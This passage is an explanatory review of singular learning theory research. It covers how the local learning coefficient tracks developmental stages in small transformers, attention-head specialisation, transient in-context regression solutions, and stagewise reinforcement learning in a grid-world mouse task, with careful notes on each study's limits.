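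The posterior also falls off exponentially with the loss, but at a different rate. Hennick and De Baerdemacker therefore describe the outcome of training as a tempered posterior, in which probabilities are raised to a power that reflects how accessible a region is. They tested this by training many copies of a small network on a simple two-class dataset and comparing the solutions with approximate samples from the posterior. Ordinary training favoured one cluster of solutions much more than the posterior did. After they corrected for accessibility, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of mismatch) of 0.009. However, the correction has an adjustable length scale, which they chose by checking how well different values fitted the training results, so some of the agreement comes from tuning.

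The idea that training is limited by which regions it can reach fits the toy model, where training never reaches the most probable polygon. But the derivation assumes large batches, a nearly steady state and a λ that is roughly constant over the region. The last two assumptions fail while a run jumps from one polygon to another. Hennick and De Baerdemacker note that their theory does not fully cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

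Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies a simpler process, in which the weights move downhill on the loss with random noise of equal strength in every direction. When the loss is zero and the learning rate is very small, the weights can move only among settings with zero loss, and Larsson finds that they tend strongly towards those with a lower λ.

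For example, the function w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes. λ is 1/2 on the axis where w₁ = 0, away from the origin, and 1/4 on the axis where w₂ = 0. Suppose the weights start on the axis where w₁ = 0. This axis is the floor of a valley whose walls get less steep as w₂ approaches zero, so the kicks can carry the weights further to the side near the origin. Because the valley widens in this way, the walls push the weights partly back towards the floor and partly towards the origin. On average, this produces a drift towards the origin of strength 2/w₂, which grows without limit as the weights get closer. Once they arrive, they move onto the other axis and stay there, so λ falls from 1/2 to 1/4 while the loss stays the same.

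The free energy formula gives the same ranking, since at equal loss the phase with the lower λ has the lower free energy. The toy model's staircases are consistent with this, because each rise in λ comes with a fall in loss. A drift toward lower λ at equal loss could contribute to the falls in the LLC that researchers later reported in transformers.

Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion but does not prove that the process converges to it. The theory also does not account for noise that differs from one direction to another, as it does in ordinary minibatch training. The proof needs a loss function that is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. The kink in the ReLU breaks this condition, so the theorem does not apply to the toy model as it stands.

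## The same measurement in transformers and reinforcement learning, 2024 to 2026

Some of the toy-model researchers and their collaborators had no list of critical points for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They instead estimated the LLC throughout training, divided training into stages by the shape of the LLC curve, and then looked for matching changes inside the network.

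### Reading stages off the curve

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, did this for two small transformers. One is a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, which learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. The other has about 50,000 parameters and learns linear regression. Each input lists pairs of x and y that follow a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the network has to predict the next y. The rule changes from one input to the next, so the network has to infer it from the examples in the input, which is called in-context learning.

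Hoogland and colleagues placed stage boundaries where the λ̂ curve levels off. They smoothed the curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and marked the points where the slope was zero or nearly zero. The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for a near-zero slope, but once these are fixed the procedure needs no further judgment. It gave five stages for each network. The regression model went through the same five stages with all five random seeds. The language model always went through the first four, and in three of the five runs the fifth split further.

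Most other measurements of the language model changed along with the stages, as they would need to for the stages to mean much. During the first stage (up to step 900), the network learned bigram statistics, or how often each token follows each other token. During the next (up to step 6,500), it began to use the position of tokens and got much better at common n-grams, here sequences of three or four tokens.

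In the third and fourth stages (up to step 17,000), the network formed an induction circuit, which continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. For example, if the name "Dursley" has appeared earlier, the circuit helps the network complete the name when its first piece appears again. The circuit consists of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Heads in the first layer attend to the previous token, and heads in the second layer use this to identify what followed the current token the last time it appeared. The first-layer heads developed mainly in the third stage and the second-layer heads in the fourth. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change corresponding to the fifth stage.

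The match is only approximate, since the heads of the induction circuit had already begun to connect in the second stage. It is also hard to say how surprising the match is, because the stages are long, the researchers chose which abilities to measure, and they did not check how well arbitrary boundaries would have matched. Still, λ̂ detected changes that simpler measures missed. In the regression model, only two of the four boundaries are clearly visible in the loss, and measures based on second derivatives detected only one.

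The version published in 2025 changed "Drives" in the title to "and". The new title fits the evidence better, because degeneracy and development changed together in the experiments, but no experiment altered one to test its effect on the other. The revised text leaves the search for a causal connection to future work.

### Falls in complexity

The regression model's loss fell in all five stages, but λ̂ did not always rise:

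| Stage | Training steps | Change in λ̂ | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | +21.4 | Outputs move close to zero, the best guess without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | +149 | In-context learning appears |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −12.3 | Performance worsens on unusually large inputs; many normalisation weights shrink to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −44.1 | Both trends continue, and the shrinkage reaches earlier layers |
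| LR5 | From 320,000 | +3.56 | None found |

The language model's λ̂ also fell in its third stage, while the first half of the induction circuit was forming.

These falls in λ break the toy model's pattern. They also seem to contradict the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis that explains it, which requires λ to rise whenever the loss falls, if the constants are ignored. The hypothesis could still hold if these stages are not transitions between critical points. LR3 and LR4, which last 86,000 and 194,000 steps, might instead be slow drifts within one region.

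Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the shrinking weights partly explain why the LLC falls in the regression model. These weights scale each dimension of the network's internal signal just before the output. As most of them go to zero, the prediction comes to depend on only a handful of dimensions. Changes to the parameters behind the other dimensions then hardly affect the loss, which lowers the LLC. For the language model, they suggest only that the fall may be related to interaction between attention heads. They call a full theoretical account an open problem.

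The estimator could also be partly responsible. Because the sampler is pulled back toward its starting point, λ̂ can fall just because the loss becomes less steep. At the settings for the regression model, a direction in which the loss is quadratic gets half its proper weight when the second derivative is about 0.2, and less when the loss is flatter. The measured curvature rose from about step 120,000 while λ̂ kept falling, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the curvature measures mostly reflect the steepest directions, which the estimator counts almost in full, so the shallow directions could still have become shallower.

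### One attention head at a time

A single LLC for a whole network can't show which part of the network is changing. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* by perturbing only the weights of one attention head, which gives an LLC for that head. They also calculated the loss on a particular kind of data, such as computer code, instead of the whole training mixture.

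They applied both to the two-layer language model. The curves for the heads started out similar and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the heads' functions as established by other methods. In the second layer, heads with a high LLC tended to have memorised many multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, possibly with gaps. Heads that followed a simple rule, such as copying an earlier pattern or closing a bracket, had lower values. This agrees with the interpretation of the LLC as the amount of information needed to specify a working solution.

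The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on general text, but one had a much higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They tested this by removing each head in turn and checking where the network's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these places tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

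The same approach led them to a previously undescribed circuit. They suspected that heads in different layers begin to work together on complicated multigrams around the third stage, when the two-layer network stops behaving like a one-layer network. To check, they used a one-layer transformer to generate text containing only the multigrams that a single layer can predict. A head's LLC on this text indicates how much information it holds about these simple patterns. From the third stage on, this value fell in the first-layer multigram heads and at first rose in the second-layer ones. The first-layer heads seemed to be shifting from simple multigrams to supporting the second layer.

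Wang and colleagues ran a direct test on a bracket-matching head in the second layer by replacing its input from the first-layer multigram heads with average values. This raised the loss on nested brackets, such as a quotation inside parentheses, and the effect appeared at the point in training expected from the LLC curves. The effect on plain parentheses was small by the end of training.

This is better evidence for the method than the match between stages and abilities, because a different technique then confirmed a specific hypothesis drawn from λ̂. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the values are accurate, though they have reason to believe that the order is right. The spurious gap between the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon in the toy model suggests that even the order may be unreliable.

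### A solution that appears and fades

Liam Carroll, who presented the toy-model result in 2023, later studied a case in which a network learns a general solution and then loses it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on a variant of the regression problem in which the hidden rules come from a fixed set of M rules. They varied M from 1 to 32,768 and also included a case with no limit.

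Two methods solve this problem well. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, fits a rule to the examples in the input and works for any rule. The other method memorises the M rules and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. For any finite M, memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, but it does worse than ridge regression on rules outside the set.

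For intermediate values of M, the transformers first moved towards ridge regression and then towards memorising, so their error on new rules fell and later rose. Earlier researchers had noticed this effect, and Carroll and colleagues found a way to plot it. They recorded the outputs of every checkpoint of every network on the same 512 inputs, then extracted the main directions in which these outputs varied. One of the two leading directions separated the two solutions, although the method did not specify either solution in advance. On a plot of both directions, the networks' paths bend towards ridge regression on their way to memorising.

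The free energy formula can explain why the networks approach ridge regression first and end up memorising. It combines a preference for accuracy with a preference for simplicity, and lets the balance between them change during training. Neither preference explains both stages on its own. If ridge regression is simpler and memorising is more accurate, the formula favours ridge regression early in training and memorising later. Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of their transformers and report that the results support this account.

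The formula also suggests that increasing M delays the crossover. Each additional rule gives the network more to memorise, which should raise λ, and it also shrinks the advantage in loss, because the two solutions' predictions become more similar as M grows. With enough rules, the crossover may never come during training. If there are very few, the memorising solution could be simpler as well as lower in loss, and there would be no period in which ridge regression was preferred.

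Like the account of the toy model, this one relies on an analogy between training time and sample size.

### From loss to regret

The most direct successor to the toy-model experiment is in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extended the free energy formula to this setting and then looked for opposing staircases. They released the paper in January and revised it in November.

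The agent learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The regret G of a policy is the best achievable expected reward minus the policy's expected reward. Elliott and colleagues use regret in place of loss, so the posterior weight of a setting w becomes its prior density times e^(−nGₙ(w)), where Gₙ is the regret estimated from n episodes. The choice follows a principle from control theory that makes probability fall exponentially with cost.

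The agent's own policy produces the data, so episodes recorded under an old policy are not a fair sample of what a new policy would do. The estimate corrects for this by weighting each episode by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The environment contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so it cancels out and only the action probabilities are needed.

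Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy then has the familiar form

F ≈ nG + λ log n

where λ now describes the geometry of the regret. The proof assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds, for example, when the environment has no randomness after the start and the network can represent an optimal policy. Edmund Lau found an error in the original wording of this assumption. For a policy that is only locally optimal, the theorem needs a further condition on the variance of the estimates, which has to be verified case by case. Every plateau before the last is at best locally optimal, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover the early steps of a staircase.

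The theorem is about the posterior and does not establish how gradient descent behaves. Elliott and colleagues drew predictions from it and tested them on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, multiplied by a discount factor for each additional step. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the others it can be anywhere. The policy is a network with 15 convolutional layers that takes the whole grid as input. There are only 14,520 possible combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the regret can be calculated exactly, much like the loss in the toy model.

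In the main experiment, the corner-only episodes made up 40% of the total and the discount factor was 0.98. Training typically paused at three kinds of policy:

| Phase | Behaviour | Mean λ̂ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2b | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
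| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

At each transition, regret dropped sharply and λ̂ rose sharply, as in the toy model. The averages come from 25 runs with different random seeds, and an automatic test of the policies detected all three phases in 23 of them. Elliott and colleagues chose this setting because it gave the largest share of runs with two transitions, so 23 out of 25 is not typical.

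They also trained 14 or 15 networks at each of twelve settings. At a discount factor of 0.99, when 60% or 70% of episodes had the cheese placed at random, the networks all skipped phase 2b and went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. At 0.98 and 70%, only some skipped it. This fits the trade-off between regret and complexity. When delay reduces the reward only slightly, replacing the wandering of phase 1 with a direct route to the corner gains little, while placing the cheese outside the corner more often increases the gain from phase 3. A few runs showed an extra phase, in which the mouse behaved optimally only on one side of the cheese.

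λ̂ seems to measure something that regret does not. Elliott and colleagues tested whether the three phases lie on a straight line when λ̂ is plotted against regret, and rejected this (p ≈ 0.0001). A curved relationship remains possible, but another experiment is more persuasive. The team estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where phases 2b and 3 are both optimal and have zero regret. The transition between them still often appeared as a spike in λ̂ or a sudden change in its slope, though these estimates were much noisier.

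The three phases depart from a straight line in a way that is awkward for the theory. The reported test implies that the first transition adds more to λ̂ per unit of regret removed than the second. According to the free energy formula, the crossover from phase 1 to phase 2b would then come at a larger sample size than the one from phase 2b to phase 3. Phase 2b would never have the lowest free energy of the three, so the posterior would skip it, yet training stopped there in almost every run. Errors in λ̂ or the neglected constants could reverse this conclusion. If it holds, each transition can still have a Bayesian antecedent when the phases are compared in pairs, but the sequence of training stages does not match the Bayesian sequence.

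λ̂ also declined gradually within phase 3 in every run. The policy and the regret barely changed during the decline, so the network was apparently finding a simpler way to represent the same behaviour. Unlike the falls in the regression transformer, this one fits the theory fairly well, since it resembles the drift towards lower λ at constant loss in Larsson's analysis.

### From measuring to steering

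The research programme has since moved beyond observing how networks learn. In a 2025 post, *Developmental interpretability ≠ interpretability-over-time*, Jesse Hoogland distinguished developmental interpretability from the wider practice of applying interpretability tools at successive points in training. In Hoogland's sense, it means modelling training as Bayesian learning, using singular learning theory to derive predictions and measuring tools, and applying these to ordinary training. Hoogland added that the tools could also serve for "active control". In January 2026, George Wang and Daniel Murfet proposed a method for such control in *Patterning: The Dual of Interpretability*. As Elliott and colleagues describe it, the method measures how small changes to the training data would alter the geometry of the loss around different solutions, then chooses the changes that favour the desired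 solution.
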